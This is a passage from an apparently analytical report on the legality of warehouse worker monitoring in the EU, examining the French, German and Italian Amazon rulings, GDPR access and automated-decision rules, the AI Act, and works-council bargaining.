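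CNIL objected separately to storage, holding that weekly statistics were enough for planning and appraisal as well as coaching. It found three further breaches. Until April 2020, Amazon did not make sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it collected their data. Its notices about video surveillance lacked required information. The video software had a weak password, and several people shared one account, which made it hard to trace who had watched what.

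When CNIL set the fine at €32 million, it took into account the several thousand people involved and the continuous pressure on them. It also reasoned that this pressure contributed to Amazon's profits and gave the company an advantage over competitors.

During the proceedings, Amazon offered to drop the "stow machine gun" indicator, raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes, and cut data storage from 31 days to seven. These promises did not help Amazon because none of the changes were in force when CNIL inspected. With the higher threshold, a picker who waits 12 minutes for a forklift to move would no longer trigger an alert.

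### What the Conseil d'État changed

The Conseil d'État ruled on 23 December 2025, more than six years after the inspections (no. 492830, available on Légifrance, the French government's legal database). According to *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, the judges held that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively infringe workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions. PPC Land gives the court's reasoning on each indicator.

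| Measurement | CNIL, December 2023 | Conseil d'État, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stow machine gun: under 1.25 seconds between stowing scans | Unlawful, because it follows work to the second | Lawful, because it flags possible errors in one task and sets no pace |
| Idle time: scanner silent for ten minutes or more | Unlawful, because workers may have to justify interruptions and other live data are enough | Lawful, because it reacts only to long gaps in direct tasks and does not govern legal breaks |
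| Latency: shorter interruptions | Unlawful, for the same reasons as idle time | Lawful, because it covers only the moments around scheduled breaks |
| Storage of all indicators for 31 days | Unlawful, because live data and weekly statistics are enough | Unlawful, because Amazon did not show that it needed each indicator for so long |

CNIL and the Conseil d'État seem to disagree because they looked at different stages of the measurement. Software has to time every gap to find those over ten minutes, and CNIL treated that timing as constant monitoring. The Conseil d'État gave more weight to what triggers the indicator, which signals idle time to a supervisor only after a gap of ten minutes.

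The court has the better argument on the stow machine gun indicator, which cannot push anybody to work faster, and 1.25 seconds is hardly enough time to inspect an item and find it a place. The idle time indicator is harder to judge. CNIL exaggerated when it warned that workers might have to justify every break, since short pauses never reach ten minutes. Its more serious point was that supervisors already had other live figures. But if those figures already show that someone has stopped, an alert after ten minutes adds little intrusion as well as little benefit.

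CNIL and the Conseil d'État also described the "latency" indicator differently. CNIL's public summary defined it as any scanner interruption of between one and ten minutes, and the Law Society of Ireland's *Watching the clock* repeats that definition. The Conseil d'État described an indicator that measures scanner activity just before and after scheduled breaks. Wolters Kluwer's account of the full CNIL decision probably explains the discrepancy. It describes interruptions of less than ten minutes at the start and end of shifts and breaks. If so, the indicator was always limited to those times, and CNIL's summary left out the restriction.

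The difference between the definitions affects how far an employer can rely on the judgment. Under the broad definition, the software would record the four minutes the picker spent on a colleague's tipped cart as latency, while under the narrow one it would do so only if the cart tipped over just before or after a break. The judgment supports checking whether people return from breaks on time, but not timing every short gap in the shift.

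On storage, Amazon lost because it could not explain why it needed each indicator for 31 days. ACA-Europe notes that the company kept all the indicators for the same period regardless of purpose. The judges did not name a lawful period, so neither 30 days nor the seven Amazon proposed can be assumed lawful. An employer has to justify how long it keeps each indicator for each purpose.

The court cut the fine to €15 million and described the storage breach as serious negligence. Amazon had not contested the breaches concerning temporary workers and video surveillance. French law does not require CNIL to show how it calculates a fine, so nobody can tell how much of the €15 million was for storage alone.

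Commentaries from before December 2025 may be out of date. BCLP (2024), a law firm's note, draws its lessons from the original CNIL decision, whose findings on the three indicators no longer stand. The judgment concerned only particular indicators with particular thresholds, so it did not approve every measure that an employer might call idle time. The court also declined to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, so courts in other member states can still reach a different result.

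### The German Amazon case at Winsen

Germany's main case concerned the Amazon warehouse at Winsen, near Hamburg. LfD Niedersachsen's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023), a press release from Lower Saxony's data protection authority, reports that the authority had forbidden Amazon to continuously collect up-to-the-minute data on the quantity and quality of each worker's performance, or to process those data further. The ban affected the basic operation of the system, because a warehouse that assigns work by live scanner data collects those figures continuously.

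On 9 February 2023 the administrative court in Hanover overturned the ban. It accepted that Amazon needed current figures to steer work through the building, see who needed training, give feedback and make personnel decisions. It also took into account that the monitoring was open and concerned people's work rather than their private conduct.

Barbara Thiel, who headed the authority, continued to disagree. She argued that the pressure to adapt and perform created by recording performance by the minute outweighed the company's economic interest. But she agreed with the judges that the German parliament urgently needed to pass clear rules on employees' data.

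The court gave the authority permission to appeal, and Thiel's office said it would study the written reasons before deciding whether to do so. Anyone who relies on the ruling should first ask the authority or the higher administrative court in Lüneburg how the case ended. Seven weeks after the ruling, the EU's Court of Justice cast doubt on the kind of general clause that German law uses for employees' data. DFN (2023), the German research network, warned in a headline that the future of the country's employee data protection law was uncertain. A German court that heard a similar case today would probably give more attention to Article 6 of the GDPR.

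The French and German cases suggest that works councils may achieve more by challenging detail and storage than by opposing live scanning altogether. Lower Saxony's authority challenged continuous collection as such and lost at first instance. CNIL challenged both collection and storage, and won only on storage. An employer can usually explain why it needs a live figure, but much less easily why it still needs that figure three weeks later.

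### Applying the test to the invented warehouse

Suppose the invented warehouse keeps every scan under the picker's name for a month. At 750 scans per shift over 22 shifts, that is 16,500 records per picker, or 1.65 million for all 100 pickers. If the purpose is a weekly appraisal, four or five weekly totals per picker would be enough. Even if the employer wanted items, hours and errors for each week, it would need at most 15 figures per picker, and it would have to explain why it needs the other 16,485 or so.

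A warehouse may have good reasons to keep some of these records, but each reason calls for a different storage period. If a customer receives the wrong blouse, the warehouse may need to trace the scan, but for stock control it needs the item, place and time more than the picker's name. If managers want to help a picker who is struggling now, they need today's scans, not those from three weeks ago.

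The table applies the five questions to six possible measurements. The conclusions are inferences from the law and the two Amazon cases, and a court could disagree with any of them.

| Measurement | Purpose | Likely verdict | Detail and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live scans by name | Assign orders and send help | Lawful | Remove names once the shift's problems are settled |
| Items per hour by name | Weekly appraisal and training | Lawful if the employer adjusts for aisle and items | Weekly totals |
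| Scanner gaps over ten minutes | Find faults and people who need help | Lawful in France on facts like Amazon's | Keep until picker and supervisor have discussed the gap |
| Every gap over one minute, all shift | Detect short pauses | Doubtful, since neither French ruling supports it | None, unless the employer can prove a need |
| Activity labels by name, every second | Score idle time | Probably unlawful | None |
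| Activity labels by aisle | Improve the layout | Probably lawful with safeguards | Totals per aisle, without names |

Deleting records quickly can disadvantage workers. A picker who disputes a 30-minute gap may need the detailed scans to show that she was clearing a pallet. If the invented warehouse deleted its records after seven days, a picker who heard about the gap more than ten days later, as some American Amazon workers did, would have no records to check. The employer could solve this by requiring managers to raise a gap while the records still exist and to drop the matter if they miss the deadline. When a picker contests a gap, the employer can keep the records of that gap until the dispute ends and delete everything else on schedule.

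### From scanner gaps to motion and video

The French judgment does not cover software that continuously labels what a worker's body is doing. Its storage ruling almost certainly applies to such software too, because data minimisation applies to every kind of personal data. The ruling would also be harder to satisfy, because at one label per second the software produces 594,000 labels per picker over 22 shifts, compared with 16,500 scans.

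The court's acceptance of the three indicators is much less likely to carry over to continuous labelling, which lacks the limits the court relied on. The "stow machine gun" indicator applied to a single task, idle time appeared only after ten minutes, and latency concerned only the moments around breaks. Continuous labelling assigns an activity to every second, whether the picker is lifting a box, stretching her back or talking to a colleague.

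An employer's best legal case for recognising activities by name is probably that only the output matters. If the system discarded each label immediately and alerted a supervisor only when a picker had not moved for ten minutes, the alert would resemble the idle-time indicator under the court's reasoning. It might even be fairer, because a picker who spent half an hour clearing a pallet would not trigger it.

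The wrist sensor is still harder to justify than the idle-time indicator, for two reasons. The indicator reused scans that the warehouse already needed for stock control, whereas an employer has to justify collecting the sensor data separately. The sensor's labels are also far less reliable than a scanner's time stamps, and at DaRA's error rate more than a quarter of them would be wrong. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and it is hard to call a measurement necessary for finding out who is resting if it often records work as rest.

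Motion data may also reveal health problems. A month of readings could show that a picker has begun to favour one arm or bend differently. Under Article 9, legitimate interest alone is not enough for data about health, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can fall under that article even if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. It is unsettled whether Article 9 covers ordinary wrist readings, but the risk is greatest if the employer or its supplier analyses them for signs of injury, fatigue or pregnancy.

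The best guide on cameras is a ruling that CNIL cited in the Amazon decision. In June 2021 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for employment disputes, considered a cook who worked alone in a restaurant kitchen under a camera that filmed him constantly. It found the surveillance disproportionate to the employer's aims of safety and hygiene. A ceiling camera that follows unnamed figures through an aisle monitors individuals less closely, although the difference shrinks once software attaches a name to each path. The packers in the invented warehouse have a stronger claim than the pickers, because a camera above a packing table films the same person for the whole shift.

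## Checking who sees the data and what decisions rest on it

Even a lawful measurement can harm workers if too many managers can open the records, or if nobody questions a figure before acting on it. The best European evidence on record-keeping comes from an Amazon warehouse at Passo Corese, near Rome, where Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company in February 2026 to stop using managers' notes on workers' health, strikes and family life. The order concerned these notes and four cameras, not activity recognition, but it shows what personal information can build up alongside performance data. The leading EU rulings on automated decisions concern consumer credit, so applying them to a warehouse requires inference.

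### Telling workers what the system records

When an employer collects data from workers, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell them the purpose, the legal ground, who receives the data, how long the data are kept and what rights workers have. A notice with only the sentence "Sensors help us improve our processes" gives a vague purpose and omits the rest. A useful notice in the invented warehouse would explain that the wrist sensor produces one activity label per second and that some labels are wrong. It would also name the people who see a picker's idle time, give the deletion date and explain how to contest an entry.

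imgpress' *Geolocalizzazione dei lavoratori, il Garante sanziona Sicuritalia* (2026) reports that the Garante fined a security firm €2,055,000 for tracking its guards' location on duty for almost nine years without informing them adequately or applying the safeguards in Italian law on remote monitoring. A security firm has to explain such tracking to its guards even though it has obvious reasons to know where they are.

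Agency workers are easy to overlook, as they were at Amazon's French warehouses, so an assessor should ask what they receive on their first day.

### The notes at Passo Corese

About 1,822 employees work at Passo Corese. The Garante opened the case on its own initiative after media reports and inspected the site from 9 to 12 February 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Personal Data* (2026), the labour inspectorate and a specialist unit of the financial police took part.

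The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026), describes a platform connected to the attendance system. After any unscheduled absence, the platform prompted the manager to hold a "welcome back" conversation. Once a month, it also used an absence score called the Bradford Factor to select people returning from certain absences and recommended conversations with them. The platform also sent prompts for birthdays and work anniversaries, and managers could hold a conversation without any prompt.

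The Bradford Factor gives more weight to short, frequent absences. The usual formula squares the number of separate absences and multiplies the result by the total days missed. A picker who misses 20 days after one operation scores 1² × 20 = 20. A colleague with a chronic bowel disease who misses eight single days scores 8² × 8 = 512, although she was away for less than half as long. The formula therefore gives high scores to people with recurring illnesses, and when a manager asks about their absences, they often have to disclose a diagnosis to answer honestly.

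Managers summarised the conversations in a free-text field, where the inspectors found notes on Crohn's disease, a pacemaker, herniated discs and high blood pressure. Other notes concerned a dying father, a sister's brain tumour and a marital separation. One manager wrote that a worker "used the strike as an excuse not to come to work". Another wrote that a worker was clearly involved in a union and that his or her behaviour needed monitoring. A third recorded that strike absences had stopped after the last conversation about them, which suggests that some workers may have felt pressure not to strike.

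Some notes mixed private matters with performance. One manager wrote that a worker kept taking breaks at the same time as a colleague, often left to go to the toilet, and had very low productivity. A pick rate would not have shown the friendship or the toilet visits, but a manager trying to explain a low rate had a reason to record them.

Amazon kept the notes throughout employment and for up to ten years afterwards. Operations managers could open the records of everyone at the site, and development teams could see unaggregated personal data. Only Employee Support staff had access limited to the conversations they had to conduct.

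An October 2022 version of Amazon's impact assessment described the platform as a tool for storing information about employees and adding to it over time. An assessor reading this should ask what limits apply to the additions and when the information is due to be deleted.

The Garante found that the notes breached an Italian rule that forbids employers from processing information irrelevant to a worker's professional aptitude. It also found breaches of the GDPR's rules on lawfulness, data minimisation and storage. The Italian rule goes further than the GDPR's protection of sensitive data, so authorities in other countries might find it harder to object to some of the notes, such as one recording that a worker plays the bass. The health notes would be hard to defend anywhere in the EU.

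### The four cameras and the limits of the order

The inspectors also found four cameras with "BATHROOM" in their names. These cameras could identify people entering the toilets and the break area, even though a privacy mask hid part of the image. In one case, after a worker made a report, the company had identified a member of the security staff who had entered a bathroom. Amazon said its cameras protect common areas such as corridors and routes to emergency exits, but other cameras nearby already covered the same areas.

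Amazon moved a vending machine into one camera's view in November 2024 but activated the mask for that camera only after 22 December 2025. A building's layout changes more often than its privacy documents, so a works council should periodically walk around the site and compare what each camera films with the approved plan.

The Garante ordered Amazon to immediately stop using the notes and the four cameras. It extended the ban to similar notes at other Italian sites and gave the company seven days to report that it had checked them. It imposed no fine and did not prohibit the absence score or the conversations, but it reserved the right to make further decisions.

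Amazon said it was examining the order closely and called the protection of employees' data "an absolute priority", Pollina and Semeraro reported for Reuters in *Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data*. The company promised to review its procedures promptly if its own analysis found any breach.

The case may not be over, because Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* names Castel San Giovanni as a second warehouse under investigation. The selected English press releases in Garante Privacy's *Press Room* include no further Amazon decision up to 27 July 2026.

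Amazon and three Italian unions have since reached agreements on some of the same subjects, although their public statements do not link these to the order. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Amazon* reports that in July 2026 they agreed not to use camera images for discipline at any of the company's 57 Italian sites. On 5 December they announced three more agreements, which include a ban on profiling workers. il Giornale's *Da Amazon premi fino a 1.200 euro. E accordo sull’IA* (2026) puts the number of workers covered at about 14,000.

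The value of the ban depends on what the parties mean by profiling. The GDPR defines it as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects, including performance at work, which would cover individual pick-rate scores. But Amazon describes the agreement as a shared framework for the tools it needs to organise work and balance flows between workstations, so it may understand the ban more narrowly.

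The agreements also introduce an annual bonus of up to €1,100 in 2027, which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Amazon Italia* describes as linked to attendance. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Amazon Italia Logistics* (2026), certain absences count as attendance, including those for cancer, hospital treatment, painful periods and gender-based violence. This protects workers who need such leave, but somebody has to record the reason for each absence. Payroll staff can check the reason and tell the line manager only whether the absence counts, which is all the manager needs to know.

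### Keeping sensitive data out of the performance file

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about health or trade union membership, or biometric data that identify a person, unless an exception applies. The main exceptions for employers cover employment-law duties and occupational medicine. Explicit consent is also an exception, but a picker's consent to her employer is rarely valid.

An idle-time flag can easily lead a supervisor to record a worker's health information. Suppose a supervisor in the invented warehouse asks a picker about a 34-minute gap, and she explains that she has Crohn's disease. He excuses the gap and enters her diagnosis as the reason, so every manager with access can now read it.

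A short list of reasons would prevent this. The supervisor could choose "equipment fault", "blocked aisle", "helping a colleague" or just "excused". A picker who needs a lasting adjustment can give the medical details to the company doctor, who tells the supervisor only what to change. Any fixed list will omit something, so the employer might keep a small text field for problems with the building or the equipment. The picker should be able to read what the supervisor enters, and the software should delete it along with the record of the gap.

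Location tags could produce data about union activity without anyone writing a note, for example by showing that a picker visits the union office every Thursday or that the same four people meet during each break. At Passo Corese a manager had to notice that two colleagues took breaks together, but software with location data could list every such pair. The simplest protection is to stop recording location in break areas and near the offices of worker representatives.

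Biometric data include physical and behavioural characteristics, but Article 9 applies only when the employer uses them to identify someone uniquely, as with a fingerprint log-in. It probably does not cover a wrist sensor that distinguishes reaching from walking, because the employer identifies the worker from a separate log-in, not from the sensor data. The CorVS+ method, which attaches identities to paths on video, comes closer to falling under Article 9, but it does not rely on a stored pattern of how a person walks. Software that recognised pickers by their gait would almost certainly be covered.

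Supervisors should be able to open only the files of the workers they are responsible for. If each of the ten supervisors in the invented warehouse can open only the files of their own ten pickers, there are 100 combinations of a supervisor and a worker's file, compared with 1,000 if every supervisor can open all 100 pickers' files. The employer can grant wider access temporarily when a supervisor is away, and it should log every time someone opens a file.

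### What a picker can find out

Under Article 15, a worker can ask for a copy of her data and for information about its purposes, recipients and storage period. The employer normally has one month to answer, and two more if the request is complex.

Three rulings of the EU's Court of Justice make the right of access more useful to warehouse workers. In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning covers a manager's notes about a worker. A 2023 ruling in a case against Austria's data protection authority requires the copy of the data a person receives to be faithful and intelligible. In *Pankki S*, also from 2023, a bank employee who was also a customer wanted to know who had looked at his account data. The court held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted the data, but not their names unless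 he needed them to exercise his rights.

A file of one picker's 594,000 activity labels from 22 shifts would make little sense on its own. The picker would also need the times, the meaning of each label and the formula used to calculate idle minutes from the labels.

Employers do not always answer access requests on time. *Sanzionata Techpartner per 25mila euro* (imgpress, 2026) reports that the Garante fined Techpartner, a supplier of equipment to the food industry, €25,500 in October 2026, partly for replying late to a former employee. Even a reply within the deadline can come too late to help a worker challenge a dismissal. In Germany, a worker generally has three weeks to bring the challenge in court, while the employer has a month to answer an access request. A works agreement could require the employer to hand over the relevant records with any warning.

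In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the rules on access requests and automated decisions, so anyone relying on Article 15 or 22 should check the text currently in force.

### Using the records for a new purpose

Whether an employer may reuse old records depends partly on how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one and how sensitive the data are. Using scans to find a missing blouse is close to their original purpose, but searching a month of scans for evidence against a particular picker is much further from it.

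Stored data make such searches possible, as a case about emails shows. The Garante fined the vehicle maker Piaggio €460,000 for systematically collecting employees' emails. According to imgpress' *Dal Garante privacy sanzione di 460mila a Piaggio & C. Spa* (2026), the company had taken 112 emails from two employees' accounts to check suspected misconduct. Some of the emails predated the suspicion by about two years. Short storage periods, also favoured in the French ruling against Amazon, limit this kind of search by leaving less data to look through.

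Recordings of manual work are also useful to developers of recognition software and robots. AWS trained its Intent Detection System on videos of stowing, although the system does not control a robot. A contract may allow the supplier to use customers' recordings "to improve our services". If the supplier trains its own products on them, it generally becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

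An employer that wanted to use its pickers' movements to train a robot would have to justify that separately from monitoring. The robot's developer would need to see how a hand grips a box but not whose hand it is, so the employer could remove names and faces first. The employer should also explain what happens if a picker later objects, because deleting a video does not remove what a model has learned from it. Workers might reasonably want to bargain over payment, since the robot could replace some of them.

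### Does a person really decide?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A dismissal clearly has legal effects. A warning that counts towards dismissal probably has a similarly significant effect, though this is less settled. A request for a supervisor to help a picker has neither kind of effect.

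Suppose the invented warehouse issues a warning for 30 idle minutes in a shift and dismisses anyone with three warnings in a year. Mislabelling adds 27 idle minutes to one picker's record every shift. On three days she also stops for seven minutes, so the system records 34. Each time, the system drafts a warning letter, and a personnel officer signs it in less than a minute without looking at the underlying data. She loses her job after the third letter, although software errors account for almost 80% of the idle time recorded on those three days.

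The employer would argue that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

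The warehouse differs from *SCHUFA* because the same employer runs the software and signs the letter. An employer could argue that the ruling does not apply, since it closed a gap that arose because two companies were involved. But the picker may not need the ruling, because a decision is solely automated on the ordinary reading of Article 22 if the personnel officer merely signs what the software drafts. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud, finding that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part.

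A works council can test for this by asking how often managers reject a flag. If the personnel officer confirmed 198 of 200 flags last year, a claim by the employer that the flags were accurate would be hard to believe, because the software is known to mislabel some pickers' work. The council can also ask how long the officer spends on each case and whether the officer has the authority to drop one.

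A real review need not take long. The officer can compare the idle labels with the scans. If a ten-minute "idle" period contains 16 scans, about what the quota requires, the label is wrong. The officer should then ask the picker what happened and record why they accepted or rejected her explanation. Supervisors can be unfair too, but a worker can at least question their reasons.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer would struggle to show that it needs software to dismiss people without a human decision, and a picker's consent would rarely be free. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

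She can also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a customer could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the customer can understand. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

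A good explanation for the picker would list the periods that made up the 34 minutes and state the 30-minute limit. It could add that the total would have been 22 minutes if the software had recognised 12 minutes at a blocked shelf as work. A printout of the neural network's parameters would not help her understand the result.

This right to an explanation is certain only for solely automated decisions. An employer that adds real human review may therefore have to tell the picker less about the software, although she can still ask for her data and challenge their accuracy.

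### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act covers only AI systems, which it defines by their ability to infer from input data how to produce an output. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so an alert after ten minutes without a scan or an absence score calculated with a fixed formula is probably not AI. A neural network that turns wrist movements into activity labels clearly is AI, and software that learned from past shifts when to send an alert probably is too.

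| Tool | AI under the Act? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after ten minutes without a scan | Probably not | GDPR and labour law only |
| Absence score from a fixed formula | Probably not | GDPR and labour law only |
| Activity labels used to evaluate named pickers | Yes | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Activity labels totalled by aisle, with no individual evaluation | Yes | Probably not high-risk |
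| Inferring frustration from a picker's face or posture | Yes | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. Suppliers must manage risks, document the system and meet accuracy standards. Employers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before putting it into use. The logs still fall under the GDPR, so the six-month rule does not justify keeping every activity label linked to a worker's name.

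These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A warehouse that buys a system in early 2027 may therefore never get the full protection of these rules unless it writes the same requirements into the contract.

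The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them, even if a person made the decision. This would help the picker whose employer has a person properly review decisions. But the right depends on the high-risk classification, so she probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

A European employer that disciplined workers using simple rules based on scans, log-ins and fixed limits, as Amazon's American warehouses did, might have no duties under the AI Act for these methods. Yet a worker can lose her job just as easily under such rules as under a neural network.

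The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial expressions, voice or movement. Recognising that a picker is reaching or standing does not count, and the Act's recitals also exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. But a supplier that used a picker's posture to label her "frustrated" or "unmotivated" would probably break the ban. An employer should check every label the product can assign, including those the employer does not intend to use.

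Software that infers emotions from text alone probably falls outside the ban, because the Commission's guidelines do not treat written text as biometric data. It can still breach other laws. On 14 May 2026 the Garante warned the company Myndoor that an add-on for Slack and Teams might violate the GDPR and Italy's privacy code. According to Maraga and Garofalo's *Osservatorio 2 2026* (2026), the add-on aims to detect workers' emotions and stress levels. A warehouse that ran similar software on messages between pickers and supervisors would face the same legal risk.

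## Consulting workers and bargaining over monitoring

A picker who objects to a wrist sensor can rarely refuse it on her own, so her influence depends mainly on her representatives and their legal powers. A German works council can block a monitoring system until it agrees to the terms or a conciliation committee sets them. A French council can only give an opinion, although a court may stop an employer that does not wait for it. EU law guarantees information and consultation but no veto. By 5 December 2026, the European Commission had not published its promised proposal on algorithmic management.

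### Why a picker's signature is not enough

The EU's data protection authorities rarely accept employees' consent as freely given, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. Their 2020 guidelines allow exceptions, such as when a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office. The employer may then ask the people who sit there for consent, provided that anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere. The European Parliament took a stricter view in its December 2025 resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, which says that consent should never be a lawful ground for automated monitoring.

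The film crew example suggests that a sensor trial is voluntary only if workers can refuse without being worse off. That is hard to ensure in the invented warehouse because everyone can see who is wearing a wristband. If 95 of the 100 pickers sign up, the other five stand out, and the high take-up may be a sign of pressure.

A credible trial would not involve supervisors. A university or the company doctor could recruit the volunteers, record them in a separate area and hold the data. The employer could pay everyone who attends the briefing, whether or not they take part. Volunteers could leave on any day and have their recordings deleted. The employer would receive only group results and would promise in writing not to use them for appraisals or quotas.

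Some workers want the data. A picker with a bad back may welcome a posture warning, and a fast picker may want proof that she has earned a bonus. Ignoring them would be paternalistic, but neither needs general monitoring. The first could use a device that deletes its readings, and the second could rely on the item counts the scanner already records. The more an employer pays pickers to wear a sensor, the harder it becomes to call their consent free. At €1 an hour, a picker who refused would lose €165 over 22 shifts.

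Another problem with individual consent is that monitoring some workers can affect their colleagues. If 30 of 100 pickers volunteered, most of them young and quick, and the employer later based a new quota on their movements, the 70 who refused would have to meet it too. In its resolution, the Parliament recognises this problem and calls for data protection "at the collective level" where employers pool workers' data.

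### What workers wanted after discussing it

*What Do Workers Want?* (Scherer, Negrón and Schwartz, 2025) reports on a deliberative poll, in which participants read balanced briefing papers, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts before giving their final answers. Ordinary surveys, by contrast, ask people about monitoring they may never have thought about. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, ran the project with Coworker.org, which supports workplace campaigns.

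The project began with a national survey of 1,800 workers to find out which kinds of surveillance worried people most. The proposals and briefing papers were then tested on ten workers. In the main poll, 186 workers took part in three sessions, 22 of them in person and 164 online, and 170 completed the final survey. The workers discussed monitoring of people who work from home, location tracking, productivity monitoring and rights over data.

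The participants strongly supported a right to know what data employers collect, a ban on surveillance outside working hours, limits on location tracking, and a ban on productivity monitoring that harms workers' mental or physical health. Support for the data rights and the health-related ban grew significantly during the discussions. Participants also became less likely to say that employers should "always" or "never" be allowed to use a form of surveillance. By the end, they were more interested in influencing their employers and more confident that they could.

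These results are more useful as a guide to bargaining than as a measure of public opinion. Even a random sample of 170 would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, and people who give up time for three sessions may care more about the issue than most. One proposal was also worded so that it was easy to support, since few people would defend monitoring that harms workers' health. It would have been harder to answer how much lost output they would accept to prevent the harm. The move away from "always" and "never" is more informative, because it suggests that informed workers would rather negotiate the conditions of monitoring than reject it outright.

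Surveys cited in the Parliament's resolution found broadly similar results in Europe, with 77% of Europeans supporting the involvement of workers in the design and adaptation of workplace technology. Fewer than half of those in work said their employer had informed them about the digital technologies it uses, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation.

### Information, consultation and agreement

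Information means the employer tells workers' representatives what it plans. Consultation means it must also hear their views and respond. Where the law requires agreement, the employer cannot go ahead until the representatives accept the system or an outside body overrules them.

| Rule | What the employer must do | If the workers' side objects |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2002/14 | Inform and consult on decisions likely to change work organisation substantially | The employer may go ahead |
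| France, Labour Code | Consult the works council before deciding to introduce a means of monitoring | The employer may go ahead once it has the opinion or the time limit has passed |
| Italy, Article 4 of the Workers' Statute | Reach an agreement with union representatives | The labour inspectorate may authorise the system |
| Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act | Reach an agreement with the works council | A conciliation committee decides |

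The German bargaining right covers technical devices "designed to" monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this to include any device that can monitor them, whatever the employer intends. In 2024 the court applied the rule to headsets that let managers in a shop listen to staff conversations, even though the system recorded nothing. An employer that deleted activity labels immediately would therefore still have to negotiate.

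If talks fail, either side can call in a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, so the works council can delay and shape a system but cannot always keep it out. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system can also bring in an expert at the employer's cost, though the two sides must agree on the choice of expert and the fee. These rights apply only in warehouses where workers have elected a works council.

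In France the works council usually has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and the law treats silence as a negative opinion. The employer can ignore the opinion, but judges can make the employer wait until consultation has finished. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools for this reason. The company argued that it was only running a pilot, but staff were already using the tools, and the judge treated this as a first stage of deployment. A warehouse that starts a trial of sensors on 20 pickers before consultation has finished could face the same objection.

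Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute allows equipment that could monitor workers remotely only for organisational needs, safety or the protection of company property, and requires a union agreement or a permit. Since 2015 it has exempted tools that workers use to do their jobs. This exemption probably covers a picker's scanner but probably not a wrist sensor, because pickers can do their job without one. It is less clear whether it covers software that turns the scanner into a motion sensor. The labour inspectorate has read the exemption narrowly for satellite tracking added to company vehicles, which suggests that the added motion sensing would need its own agreement.

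Article 4 also lets employers use lawfully collected data for any purpose connected with the employment, including discipline, if they have properly informed their workers. An Italian union that wants to prevent disciplinary use therefore has to negotiate a ban, as the unions at Amazon did for camera images in July 2026.

Employers object that a veto delays useful tools, including those that reduce strain, and gives a works council leverage over unrelated matters. A veto does cause delay, but consultation that starts after the employer has signed the contract leaves little to discuss. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) makes this criticism of late consultation and argues that bargaining should cover a system's design as well as its introduction. It cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved productivity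 gains while improving job quality. Three firms are too few to settle the matter, and German managers are used to works councils.

### Agreements still have to comply with the GDPR

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 19 December 2024 in *K GmbH* (C-65/23) that a works council's agreement is not enough to make a system lawful. In 2017 a German company had moved personnel data to a server in the United States to test new software. A works agreement listed the data the company could transfer, but it also sent other details, including salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. One employee claimed €3,000 in damages.

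Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries, and the parties to collective agreements, write more specific rules for employees' data. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice whether such an agreement only had to meet the conditions in Article 88 itself. The Court of Justice answered that the agreement must also respect the general rules on necessity, legal grounds and sensitive data in Articles 5, 6 and 9. The parties have some discretion in deciding what is necessary, but judges can review their decision in full. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee who brought the case €200 for losing control of their data.

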